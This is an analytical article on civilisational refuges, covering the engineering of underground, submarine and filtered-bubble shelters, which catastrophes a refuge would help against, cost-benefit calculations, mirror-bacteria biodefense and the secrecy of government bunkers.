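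A refuge would therefore have to spread its heat through a much larger volume. Baum and colleagues suggest using networks of pipes in the rock, flowing groundwater or a site in ice. With the manual's values, a metre of pipe in its own borehole could carry away about 75 watts for ten years if the holes were tens of metres apart. The table shows only the heat from food production, including the reactor's waste heat.

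| Source of food | Share of electricity that becomes food | Electricity | Total heat | Pipe in rock | Or ice melted per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen-eating bacteria | 18% | 101 kW | 300 kW | 4 km | 78 tonnes |
| Chemical synthesis | 10% | 182 kW | 550 kW | 7 km | 140 tonnes |
| Algae under lamps | 4% | 450 kW | 1,400 kW | 18 km | 350 tonnes |
| Crops under lamps | 1.8% | 1,000 kW | 3,000 kW | 40 km | 780 tonnes |

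Air, water, lighting and kitchens would add to this. One of the Greenbrier's generators could supply about 0.6 kilowatts per occupant, while Turyshev allows 3 kilowatts per occupant for everything except lamps and dehumidifiers in a sealed settlement. For 150 people, these figures give 90 to 450 kilowatts of electricity. Even with stored food, the refuge might therefore need 4 to 18 kilometres of pipe. Growing all its food under lamps would add another 40 kilometres.

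Storing the heat in water works only for short periods. The Army manual's example installation gives off about 590 kilowatts for ten days, and would need some 4,500 tonnes of water to store that heat if the rock absorbed none of it. Ten years at the same rate would take 1.65 million tonnes, nearly a hundred times what Cheyenne Mountain's reservoir holds.

Flowing groundwater is much better. A flow of 13 litres a second, warmed by 10°C, would carry away all the heat from chemical synthesis, while lamp-grown crops would need about 70 litres a second. The refuge would then depend on that flow continuing for ten years.

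A refuge could also be built in glacial ice. USAERDL, a US Army engineering laboratory, concluded from work at Camp Century, an American base under the Greenland ice, that wells melted into a glacier could absorb a reactor's waste heat. The wells also provided clean drinking water. But glaciers move and slowly deform any tunnels in them, and survivors would emerge a long way from farmland.

A deeper refuge is harder to cool. Turchin and Green note that rock warms by about 25°C per kilometre of depth. If the rock near the surface is 11°C, the rock one kilometre down would be about 36°C, only 2°C below the Army manual's limit for the cooling water.

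### Repairs without suppliers

Several of these systems would kill everyone if they failed for long. The obvious precaution is to have two of each. Turyshev gives a formula for how often both would be out of action at the same time:

rate ≈ 2λ²τ

Here λ is how often each machine fails and τ is how long a repair takes. If each machine fails once in ten years and repairs take a week, both will be down at once about every 2,600 years. If the residents needed six months to make a missing part, both would be down about once a century, a roughly 10 per cent chance over a ten-year stay. Spare parts and people who can fit them may therefore matter more than better machines. Two identical machines could also fail together because of a shared design fault or contaminated water, in which case the formula greatly underestimates the risk.

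A refuge with a farm would also need stored food. Turyshev assumes that restarting a failed crop section takes 120 days. If all the crops failed, 150 people would need about 11 tonnes of dry food to last until the next harvest.

*The Bunker Fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people only find out whether a bunker works when the catastrophe comes. It favors building underground farms, water treatment and other services beneath an existing town, so that people use and repair them every day. A permanently staffed refuge would partly answer this objection, since residents would notice a broken pump or a bad door seal.

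But running a refuge with yearly deliveries of fresh food and spare parts would not show that it could last ten years without them. Full proof is unachievable in any case. Turyshev calculates that it would take about 30,000 habitat-years without a disaster to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a design had a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century. For a ten-year stay, the same reasoning gives about 3,000 habitat-years.

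### Converted submarines

Turchin and Green propose putting the refuge in the sea, which removes the heat problem. Nuclear submarines already make oxygen and fresh water, and they would be hard for hostile survivors to reach.

Turchin and Green's main example is a retired Ohio-class submarine with its weapons removed. Replacing its 24 missiles, which weigh 1,416 tonnes in total, with the same weight of supplies would give each of 155 crew members 5 kilograms a day for five years. At 2 or 3 kilograms a day the supplies would last 8 to 12 years, but Turchin and Green think a submarine can go only about five years without an overhaul in port, because of corrosion, sea life on the hull and worn-out parts. The longest known stay underwater is about three months. Submarines typically use up chemicals to remove carbon dioxide, so a longer stay would require a renewable method.

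They estimate that a conversion would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, or at most about $6.5 million per place. They suggest an international crew, perhaps under the United Nations flag, and yellow paint to show that the vessel is peaceful.

An even cheaper option is to leave military submarines in service, add more women to their crews, and stock them with seeds, books and survival equipment. Turchin and Green put the cost at up to $100 million and think it could create 20 to 60 small refuges. Each would last only about four months without resupply, but if the submarines left port at different times, some might already be at sea when an outbreak began. The crews would still have to come ashore and grow food, so a later version of the plan gives each submarine its own island with docks, stores and fertile land.

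Turchin and Green estimate that submarines would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the disaster. They warn that a large programme could take money from better ways of preventing a disaster.

### No refuge yet

There is no public evidence that anyone has built a refuge of this kind. A commenter on *The Bunker Fallacy* knew of no bunker built to preserve civilisation indefinitely. In 2022 a three-person working group published *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, saying it had a provisional plan and was looking for technical help. The group wanted several refuges in different places, some of them very secret, though not the first one.

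More recent projects have other purposes. NDTV's *US Company Unveils $300 Million Doomsday Bunker* (2025) describes a private luxury shelter complex in Virginia for very rich clients, which the company planned to open in 2026. Kluger's *Colossal Biosciences to Build World's Largest Genetic BioVault in Dubai* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company announced a vault in Dubai that will hold genetic samples from more than 10,000 species, but no people.

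## Which catastrophes a refuge would help with

Even a refuge that worked perfectly would add little if the disasters it could withstand left plenty of people alive elsewhere. In Beckstead's analysis, a refuge makes a difference only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could manage without them. He leaves aside how likely each catastrophe is and asks which proposed catastrophes could meet the last two conditions.

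| Class | Examples | Main problem for a refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | physics disasters, alien invasion | the occupants die too |
| Not destructive enough | earthquakes, hurricanes | outsiders recover without help |
| Lasting environmental damage | climate change, supernovae | the damage outlasts the stay |
| Sole survivors | engineered pandemic, cobalt bombs | it is hard to kill everyone else |
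| Global food crisis | asteroid, supervolcano, nuclear winter | outsiders hold far more food |
| Social collapse | extreme war or pandemic | outsiders hold most of the people and skills |

### Too much damage or too little

The most destructive class of catastrophe includes a physics experiment accidentally creating a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. No refuge would be deep enough to protect against that. Beckstead puts runaway AI in the same class because a powerful hostile force could probably destroy any survivors.

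Earthquakes are at the other extreme. Under Hanson's power law, an earthquake could be large enough to kill everyone, but Beckstead points out that rock breaks before it can store enough strain for one much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Hanson gave an exponent of 0.41 to two kinds of disaster, earthquakes and wars, so only wars remain as a possible cause of extinction from that pair.

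If environmental damage lasts longer than a refuge can support its occupants, they come out into the same ruined world as everyone else.

### Almost no sole survivors

The case for a refuge is clearest for a disaster that only its occupants would survive. Beckstead finds just two candidates, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb, and he doubts both.

To cause extinction, a pandemic would have to reach people who have almost no contact with the rest of the world. The advocacy group Survival International estimates that there are more than 100 such "largely uncontacted" peoples. Someone determined to kill them all could spray a pathogen from crop-dusting planes, or engineer one that spreads through animals or the environment. Beckstead thinks this is possible but would take a special effort. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, are a newer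 candidate for a pathogen that could reach these peoples.

A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a casing of ordinary cobalt, which the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so 27 per cent would remain after ten years and about one part in 2,700 after 60 years. Radiation from ordinary fallout takes about a month to drop to one part in 2,700 of its level one hour after the explosion. People in a refuge with ten years of food might therefore have to come out while the radiation from a cobalt bomb was still lethal.

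According to Beckstead, there is no public record of anyone building a cobalt bomb. A 1950 analysis found it uncertain whether the cobalt would absorb the neutrons as intended, and unlikely that the fallout would spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Jebari says any nuclear power could make one, but he describes it as contaminating "an area", which is much easier than contaminating the whole planet.

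### Submarines, shelters and isolated peoples

Many people already live or work in places that would protect them from a global catastrophe. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each with a crew of over 100. If a third of the submarines were at sea, they would have carried about 2,000 people, though nearly all crew members were men at the time. Governments have bunkers, and Radius Engineering, an American shelter builder, estimated in about 2010 that 10,000 people had access to its shelters. Isolated peoples have the further advantage of already knowing how to live without industry.

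A new refuge makes the difference between survival and extinction only if humanity would not survive in existing bunkers, in submarines or among isolated peoples. Disasters that severe are hard to find, but they are possible in theory because each of these substitutes has a weakness. Most bunkers are empty until someone gives a warning, submarines run out of food within months, and isolated peoples have little resistance to outside diseases. All three could fail against a pathogen that spread undetected, reached every continent and persisted in the environment for years.

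Beckstead thinks a better argument for refuges in a pandemic may be that their occupants could be the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced civilisation. He cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that modern technology depended on a particular set of scientific and industrial practices that arose in Europe and might never have arisen anywhere else. If so, isolated peoples could survive indefinitely without ever industrialising. But this argument is about recovery, since humanity would have escaped extinction with or without refuges. On Mokyr's view, people from a refuge might also fail to rebuild an advanced civilisation.

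### Food and coordination

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear wars would leave many people alive at first and then threaten them with hunger. Beckstead thinks extinction would still be unlikely, because our ancestors lived through many supervolcanic eruptions, including Toba's about 74,000 years ago. Survivors today would also have grain stores, livestock, fisheries and food in shops, which together hold far more than a refuge could add.

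The difficulty would be sharing the food. Suppose the world's stocks could feed everyone for four months, and harvests failed for five years. If everyone got an equal share, they would all run out in the fifth month, but the same food could carry one person in fifteen through all five years if nobody else ate any. A secret, well-stocked refuge could avoid both fighting over food and pressure to share it, and Beckstead accepts that its occupants might then be the only survivors. He adds that an isolated community of survivalists or an armed group holding a few grain elevators could achieve the same result.

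In a social collapse, he expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive the initial disaster, which would be at least 800,000 people today. Most houses, farms and mines would remain. A refuge of 150 people would hold at most 0.02 per cent of the survivors, and the rest would include plenty of farmers and hunters.

A refuge could add a group that has people, food, tools and skills in one place and is used to working together. Suppose only one in fifty of the 800,000 survived the collapse, as Hanson speculates. If the remaining 16,000 people were spread evenly, each would have about 9,000 square kilometres of land, so someone with seed could be several days' walk from anyone who knew how to plant it. Beckstead considers isolation and coordination the most promising reasons to build a refuge and says they may deserve more attention from its advocates. But real survivors would not be spread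 evenly, and a remote farming village also has skills, tools and neighbours who cooperate, although it probably lacks several years of hidden food.

### Dangers nobody has foreseen

Jebari's lifeboat argument doesn't depend on any particular catastrophe in the table. Beckstead replies that the known catastrophes fail his test for general reasons. They tend to kill too many people or too few, or they work through hunger and social collapse, where a refuge has only a small advantage. He expects the same of unforeseen catastrophes.

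This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't entirely rule out Jebari's argument. Beckstead considers about sixteen kinds of catastrophe and finds that two of them, pandemics and nuclear war, include a version in which a refuge could conceivably hold the only survivors. If unforeseen dangers are similar, perhaps one in eight would also have such a version, though it might be as far-fetched as a cobalt bomb. The list also covers only catastrophes that researchers had imagined by 2015.

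He also leaves out combinations of disasters, on the grounds that two independent catastrophes are very unlikely to coincide. But disasters might not be independent. A world war could lead to both a nuclear winter and the release of a biological weapon, and people who survived one in a remote village might not survive the other.

### China and Western Australia during COVID-19

*Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) treats China and Western Australia as examples of refuges and compares their infection rates with those elsewhere. Both places relied on border controls, testing and quarantine. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had recorded about 1,300 cases and nine deaths among 2.7 million people. Its case rate was less than a hundredth of that in New South Wales. For China, the paper cites an estimate of 1,358 infections per 100,000 people, compared with 98,556 in the United States.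 Some observers suspect that China under-reported its deaths, but the gap is so large that China probably still did better than the United States.

Baum and Adams call these "open" refuges because they kept trading with the outside world. Western Australia went on exporting iron ore, and in 2019–20 it was the only Australian state whose economy grew. Its border restrictions lasted 697 days, until 3 March 2022, according to *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19*.

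The Omicron variant, which spread much more easily, showed the limits of this approach. By the time Western Australia opened its border, most residents had been able to get vaccinated, and Omicron was already spreading there. Shanghai's lockdown in April 2022 was so strict that it caused food shortages. Baum and Adams concluded that an open refuge might not work against such an infectious pathogen. A deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to keep it out, but if it got in, it could also disable the staff who run the quarantine.

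COVID-19 tested only part of what a refuge has to do, because the two places protected their own people but the rest of the world never needed their help to recover. Baum and Adams say the evidence gives at most limited support for underground or underwater refuges, since neither place was isolated before the pandemic began.

If anything, their findings strengthen Beckstead's point about substitutes. If a much deadlier virus had spread in the same way and Western Australia had kept it out, the state's surviving population would have been about 2,000 times the 1,300 founders that Bradshaw and colleagues estimated, so a bunker for 150 people would have added almost nothing.

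### What citizens would pay

Closing Western Australia's border protected people who were already alive, so a government could justify it to voters. A small staffed refuge is harder to justify that way. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use, which puts a dollar value on reducing people's risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figures for 2021 range from about $7 million to $16.5 million per life saved.

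Prevention does well by this standard. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They judge that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7 million each and with a steep discount for the delay, these lives are worth $646 billion. But the 0.1 points are a judgement, and if the reduction were half as large, the benefit at these cautious values would be less than the programme's maximum cost.

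A refuge would save too few living people to pass the same test. Shulman and Thornley call it a "pure longtermist good", meaning something that does little for the present generation but improves humanity's long-term prospects. They think people who care about the distant future should try to persuade their fellow citizens, and governments should fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay, rather than impose them on unwilling taxpayers. As a precedent, a Justice Department analysis of rules on access to buildings appealed to what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

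If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley say is enough for extensive refuges. Whether it is enough depends on the price of a refuge. At Jebari's lower figure of $2 billion, the budget would pay for one in about 15 months, but at $20 billion it would take 12 years, not counting running costs.

It is also unclear whether people would pay even $5. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. These answers suggest that the argument can persuade people, but respondents could agree with it without paying anything.

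### A break-even calculation

How much would future people have to count for a refuge to be worth its cost? The answer depends on several numbers that nobody knows well, so the following are assumptions:

- **Cost (C):** $1 billion a year. This spreads Jebari's higher building cost of $20 billion over 50 years and adds $600 million a year for running the refuge.
- **Danger (q):** a one in 5,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. In a 2008 survey cited by Shulman and Thornley, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2 per cent, which is close to this rate.
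- **Success (r):** a 1 per cent chance that the refuge prevents extinction when such a pandemic happens. This is the lower end of Turchin and Green's range for submarines.
- **Future lives (F):** 10 billion people who would be born only if humanity survived.
- **Value of a life today (v):** $7 million.

If only the occupants' lives count, the refuge has no realistic chance of justifying its cost. Saving all 150 residents is worth $1.05 billion on this scale, so the refuge would have to save all of them from certain death almost every year to break even.

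If future people count, the refuge breaks even when each future life has a weight w, relative to a life today, of

w = C / (q · r · F · v) ≈ 0.7%

A future life would need to be worth about 1/140 as much as a present one. The result depends heavily on the refuge's chance of success.

| Chance that the refuge prevents extinction | Weight a future life needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.7% |
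| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 71% |

Someone who shares Beckstead's doubts might choose one of the lower rows. If a reader expects humanity to last for millions of years, they would use a much larger number of future lives. Using a trillion lives instead of 10 billion would make every weight in the table a hundred times smaller.

It also matters when those lives occur. US agencies discount future benefits, and at 2 per cent a year, one of the lower rates they use, a life 250 years from now counts for about 1/140 of a life today. A group of 150 founders growing by 1 per cent a year would need more than 1,500 years to produce 10 billion descendants, so with ordinary discounting the refuge's benefits fall far short of its cost. The case for a refuge depends on the view that people matter about equally whenever they live, and that it is a loss if they never exist.

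Even on that view, the money might do more good elsewhere. Beckstead suspects that biosecurity, nuclear security and ways to scale up food production after a disaster would reduce the risk more than refuges would, although he doesn't work out the comparison. Preventing a catastrophe would also save people who are alive now.

### Whether an escape route weakens prevention

A refuge could also do harm if it made people less determined to prevent disasters, just as insurance can make people less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Campaigners against nuclear weapons similarly object that bunkers make nuclear war look survivable and distract from the need to stop the spread of such weapons, according to Xia (2024) in *Nuclear bunker sales increase, despite experts' warning of no use for protection*. In ABC News' *Takeaways from the AP's reporting on nuclear bunkers*, Alicia Sanders-Zakre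 of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons says bunkers help a population "psychologically endure the possibility of a nuclear war".

Even a small effect could matter. If a refuge would prevent extinction in one in a hundred catastrophes, the whole benefit would be cancelled if such catastrophes became about 1 per cent more frequent. The increase would also mean more disasters that kill almost everyone.

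One reply is that a refuge like Jebari's could save hardly anyone. With 150 places and eight billion people, the average person has about a one in fifty million chance of being inside, and his age limit of 40 would exclude most heads of government. The people who decide about war or laboratory safety would have as much to lose as before. The objection is stronger against private shelters and bunkers for leaders, because people who influence the risk may expect to survive in them.

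The closest experimental evidence comes from solar geoengineering, or cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, which critics fear will weaken efforts to cut emissions. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes a study that found such an effect when researchers presented the technology as a "great solution" that needed little else, but not when they presented it neutrally, as a supplement to emissions cuts, with its own risks. SRM360 warns that individual attitudes are a poor guide to how governments and companies would behave. Still, a refuge's backers would be wise to describe it as a last resort that would probably fail.

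## Filtered shelters against mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of scientists warned against trying. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how their technical report and an article in *Science* cooled earlier enthusiasm for the idea. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them, which could let them persist in soil and dust.

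People might have some defences against mirror bacteria. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some ordinary bacteria have mirror-form amino acids in their outer capsules, and the body can make antibodies against these. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, expect some existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria. But antibiotics usually need help from the immune system, so every patient might respond like someone with a severe immune deficiency. Cooper and Sweere also think clearing the bacteria from the environment would be close to hopeless, so anyone who wanted to avoid infection would need clean air for a very long time.

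### A bubble inside a building

Ulrik Horn, who used to work in wind energy, has started a company to make shelters for this purpose. He looked for the cheapest space that would keep out almost every airborne particle, and settled on an inflatable plastic bubble with two rooms and an airlock. Air enters through several filters in series. A fan holds the bubble under positive pressure to keep unfiltered air out, as the blower does in a Swiss shelter.

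Wind is a problem for this design. When moving air hits a surface, it exerts a pressure of about

p = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre) and v is the wind speed. A gust of 13 metres a second, or 47 kilometres an hour, exerts about 100 pascals. If that is more than the extra pressure inside the bubble, the gust could push outdoor air in through a gap. Horn therefore wants people to put the bubble inside a garage, barn or warehouse.

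### The 14-log target

Horn's calculation is for four people who stay inside for a year. He allows each of them 40 cubic metres of air a day, or 160 in total. That comes to about 58,000 cubic metres a year, which he rounds up to 100,000. For the outdoor air he assumes 10 million microbes per cubic metre, roughly the highest count on record for a dust storm. The filters would then face

100,000 × 10,000,000 = 10¹² microbes

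Horn assumes a single microbe could kill everyone inside, and he wants at most a 1 per cent chance that one gets through in the year. The filters can therefore let through only one microbe in 10¹⁴, a 14-log reduction.

The best evidence that filters can do this comes from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, which tested filters in series against plutonium dust in the 1970s. Horn reports that they achieved 12 logs on average and 10 at worst. The 14-log target is therefore an extrapolation, a hundred times better than the average result and ten thousand times better than the worst. Even without Horn's rounding, 12 logs would leave a 44 per cent chance of at least one microbe getting in during the year, and 10 logs would let in about 58.

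Horn is fairly certain that better filtration can close the gap. A single high-efficiency (HEPA) filter of the type he describes lets through one particle in 2,000, so five in a row would give more than 16 logs if each worked as well as the first. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They say the same Los Alamos work suggests diminishing returns from each extra filter, and they want new experiments to settle the question. One plausible reason is that the particles that pass the first filter are mostly of the sizes that filters catch least well.

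A complete shelter would be very hard to test at this level. If engineers filled the air outside a bubble with 10 million harmless particles per cubic metre and counted those that got in, it would take about 170 years for 10¹⁴ particles to reach the filters at an airflow of 160 cubic metres a day. With a cloud a thousand times denser, it would still take two months. Testing each filter separately and multiplying the results would be much quicker, but the answer would be right only if each filter worked as well in series as it did alone.

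The calculation's air supply of 40 cubic metres per person per day also looks too small. That is about twice what a person breathes, but ventilation also has to remove carbon dioxide, which at that rate would build up to about 1.3 per cent, three times NASA's limit for its crews. Staying within the limit would take nearly 150 cubic metres. This would raise the yearly risk at 14 logs only to about 2 per cent, but the bubble would need more fan power.

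### Why RAND asks for eight logs

Patel and colleagues consider three kinds of biological catastrophe. In the "fast" scenario, a lethal disease spreads quickly from person to person. In the "silent" scenario, the disease infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms. In the "saturating" scenario, a microbe such as a mirror bacterium multiplies in the environment until it contaminates outdoor air, water and surfaces. The study's requirement is much lower than Horn's, but the study is not an independent check on his work because he is one of its authors.

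The study assumes that the microbe takes a year to reach its final concentration of a million per cubic metre, which is about the concentration of all bacteria in outdoor air today. The figure used for the average over that year, 10,000 per cubic metre, is a rough guess. At that average, a worker who breathes one cubic metre an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year would need protection that cuts exposure about 100-million-fold (8 logs) to inhale less than one microbe.

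| | Horn's bubble | RAND's saturating scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes per cubic metre outdoors | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Air counted over a year | 100,000 m³ for four people | 8,760 m³ for one person | 11 |
| Microbes allowed in that air | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Reduction needed | 14 logs | 8 logs | about a million |

The lower figure would also allow many more deaths. RAND aims to keep more than half of essential workers uninfected. But with 8 logs, each worker would inhale 0.88 microbes on average, and if the microbes arrived at random, about 58 per cent of workers would inhale at least one. Eight logs would also be enough only for the first year. Once the outdoor concentration reached a million, people would need 10 logs for the same level of risk.

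RAND's most protective design is a sealed warehouse or gymnasium with two HEPA filters on its air supply and smaller pressurised tents inside. People would wear respirators while they worked in the main hall and take them off in the tents to eat and sleep. For a given outdoor concentration, the concentration indoors is

indoor / outdoor = (Q(1 − E) + L) / (λ + Q + L)

Here Q is the filtered air supply, L is the air that leaks in, and λ is the rate at which indoor air cleaners remove microbes, all in air changes per hour. E is the share of microbes that the supply filters catch. With Q and λ both at 1, no leakage, and filters that pass one microbe in 100 million, the air in the hall has 200 million times fewer microbes than the air outside. If one-millionth of an air change per hour leaked in, the protection would fall a hundredfold. The design therefore depends on positive pressure keeping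 out all unfiltered air, and Patel and colleagues want researchers to check whether it does so in large buildings, in wind and at doors. They knew of no structure tested to the 8-log standard.

### What a place would cost

Horn estimates that the materials for a six-person bubble would cost $46,400, or about $7,700 per place. The estimate includes food, a power supply and equipment for going outside, but not labour, design, company overheads or profit. It also assumes the occupants already have a building to put the bubble in. Power would cost more in places with dark winters. With four occupants, as in the filter calculation, the materials would cost about $11,000 per place.

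Even if the true price were several times higher, this would be very cheap for a refuge. At $7,700 each, places for 1,300 founders, the number Bradshaw and colleagues estimated, would cost $10 million, compared with at least $2 billion for Jebari's refuge for 150. But the bubbles would lack the farm and reactor that Jebari's refuge would have.

### Weak links

Filters can protect only the air that passes through them, and several other parts of the plan are much weaker.

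- **Suits.** The best protective suits Horn found cut exposure by a factor of more than 50,000, or between 4 and 5 logs. At RAND's first-year average, someone outside for four hours a day would inhale 0.8 microbes a day. RAND's own formula calls for a factor of about 15 million for those hours. (The study prints 43.8 million, which is the figure for 12 hours a day.) A gastight suit with its own recycled air should do better in theory, but the study has no estimate of how such suits perform in practice.
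- **Water.** Horn thinks badly polluted water could contain 100 million microbes per millilitre. If heating achieved 10 logs, each litre would still contain about ten. He recommends old aquifers that surface water takes more than a century to reach. Tanks filled before the outbreak would also be safe, and a year's drinking water for six people takes up only about 7 cubic metres.
- **Power.** If the fan stops, the bubble loses the pressure that keeps outdoor air out. A half-litre breath of outdoor air would contain about five microbes at RAND's average concentration and 5,000 at Horn's. Horn hopes the government would keep the grid running, with solar panels, batteries and a propane generator as an alternative.
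- **Tears.** Outward airflow should protect against a pinhole, but a long rip could let the pressure collapse. Horn points to fabrics from bubble hotels, in which small tears don't spread. Hotel guests, though, can leave if one does.
- **Food.** Stored staples would last for years, but fats go rancid and vitamins break down. Horn suggests refrigeration and a few indoor plants.

Horn would count it as a success if 70 per cent of the bubbles worked in a crisis, but whether that is enough depends on how long they have to work. If 30 per cent of the remaining bubbles failed each year, only 17 per cent would still work after five years.

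People in the bubble also can't count on waiting the danger out, because mirror bacteria, unlike fallout or volcanic dust, might never go away. Horn therefore sees the shelters as a way to keep people alive until someone else makes it possible to live outside again.

### The four pillars

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity team at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has proposed a broader plan with "four pillars". It is meant to work against any engineered microbe, including ones nobody has thought of. He thinks the first three pillars might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

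| Pillar | Target | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 30 million for essential workers in the United States, available within 24 hours | under $500 million |
| Hardened buildings | ordinary people can retrofit a building within two weeks and get 3 to 5 logs | $5–10 million a year |
| Detection | a warning at least a month before most people are infected | under $100 million a year |
| Medicines | new treatments and vaccines once the threat is known | not stated |

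The respirators are reusable rubber masks that filter out at least 99 per cent of particles. They would have to cost less than $17 each to stay within the budget, but the plan lists a current price of up to $50. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make them for under $5.

Masks work best against diseases that spread between people. If everyone's mask reduces the microbes in both inhaled and exhaled air by a factor of 100, exposure falls by a factor of 10,000. Against bacteria already in the outdoor air, only the wearer's own mask helps. At RAND's average concentration, a worker with a protection factor of 100 would inhale about 100 microbes an hour. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that such masks would be enough against mirror bacteria.

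The detection target assumes that infections double every three days. They would double ten times in a month, so the system would have to detect a disease when only about one person in a thousand had caught it. Patel and colleagues describe a similar system for the United States that would sequence genetic material from nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater. They estimate it would cost about $260 million a year, well over twice the budget in the four-pillars plan.

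### Clean rooms from tape and towels

Bubbles for all 340 million Americans would cost about $2.6 trillion at Horn's price. The second pillar therefore relies on people improvising clean rooms from fans, filters, tape and blankets. In 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that tape and towels alone had cut the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold in slapdash early tests. It wants instructions published by the end of 2027 that untrained households can follow to get a thousandfold reduction for at least a week.

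A thousandfold (3-log) reduction would be a big improvement on an ordinary bedroom, but at RAND's average concentration, someone in an improvised room would still inhale about 240 microbes a day. Such rooms would be enough only if the outdoor air were much cleaner than RAND assumes, or if infection took many microbes rather than one. Both are possible, since RAND chose its values to be close to the worst case.

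Pressurising a single room with filtered air is more realistic than pressurising a whole house. A typical older house in the north-eastern United States leaks about 113 cubic metres of air a minute in a standard test at 50 pascals. Holding it at 25 pascals, enough to resist a wind of only 23 kilometres an hour, would take roughly 70 cubic metres a minute. The strongest household furnace fans move less than 60, and a fine filter would slow them further. Careful sealing usually cuts the leakage by a quarter to a third, which would be just enough for such a fan to pressurise the house without a filter.

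A battery could also keep a room supplied with clean air through a power cut. A small HEPA purifier costs about $160, and a battery with the necessary parts about $190. On a low setting, the purifier should deliver 4 cubic metres of clean air a minute for nearly 13 days. This figure is for a purifier in an open room, and it would deliver less if it had to pressurise a sealed one.

Much more money is going into cleaner air for everyday life. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* in June that the US government was spending $150 million on clean indoor air technology. One prototype might eventually protect children in day care from airborne diseases. This research could produce cheaper sensors and air cleaners, but a shelter would need many times the protection that can greatly reduce infections in a day-care centre. For shelters, Patel and colleagues recommend a six-month research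 project costing tens of millions of dollars, followed by prototypes.

### Many places after a warning

Horn would have governments prepare to produce thousands of cheap bubbles and put them up once a threat appeared, whereas Jebari would isolate 150 people in advance in one expensive, self-sufficient site. Like the Swiss and Finnish shelters, Horn's bubbles would draw in filtered outside air and depend on the surrounding society for almost everything else.

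This approach depends on advance warning, so it would fail against the silently spreading disease that Jebari had in mind. People might have more warning of mirror bacteria. RAND assumes that people would detect the bacteria quickly, as plants and animals near the release began to die, and that the outdoor concentration would keep rising for up to a year. Manufacturers could use that time only if they had already finished and tested a design.

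Having many survivors would matter more in this case than in most others. With the bacteria still outside, survivors would have to develop vaccines and produce food without open fields, for example by growing edible bacteria in tanks. Both would require factories, laboratories and a working power grid. Estimates of the workforce needed to keep essential services running in the United States alone range from 12 to 45 million people. Jebari's 150 residents would have little chance of making the surface habitable again by themselves.

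## How long secret facilities stayed secret

Jebari's refuge would depend on secrecy, as the Greenbrier did. A refuge might have to stay hidden for a century before anyone needed it, but the best-known government sites stayed secret for a few decades at most.

| Site | Work began | Came to light | Years | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier, United States | 1958 | 1992, in newspapers | 33 | a tip, probably from a federal official |
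| Mount Weather, United States | 1954 | 1974, in newspapers | 20 | an airliner crash |
| RSG-6, Britain | — | 1963, in a pamphlet | — | a workman's talk, then a break-in |
| Government bunker, West Germany | 1960 or 1962 | by 1967, in East German files | at most 7 | spies |
| Missile silo fields, China | — | 2021, in the press | still under construction | commercial satellite images |

Mount Weather shows that it can be unclear when a secret facility has been exposed. In December 1974 an airliner flew into the mountain, and the news coverage drew attention to the government site there. Yet in 1992 the Los Angeles Times still reported that nobody had disclosed the exact location of the president's bunker in the Virginia mountains, while a list in the same article placed Mount Weather in the Blue Ridge.

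### A town that kept quiet

The builders of the bunker at the Greenbrier hotel could hide its purpose but not its construction. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades*, local people noticed an enormous hole, guards, daily truckloads of concrete and huge steel doors. Within weeks, many realised that the hotel's new wing would hold more than guest rooms.

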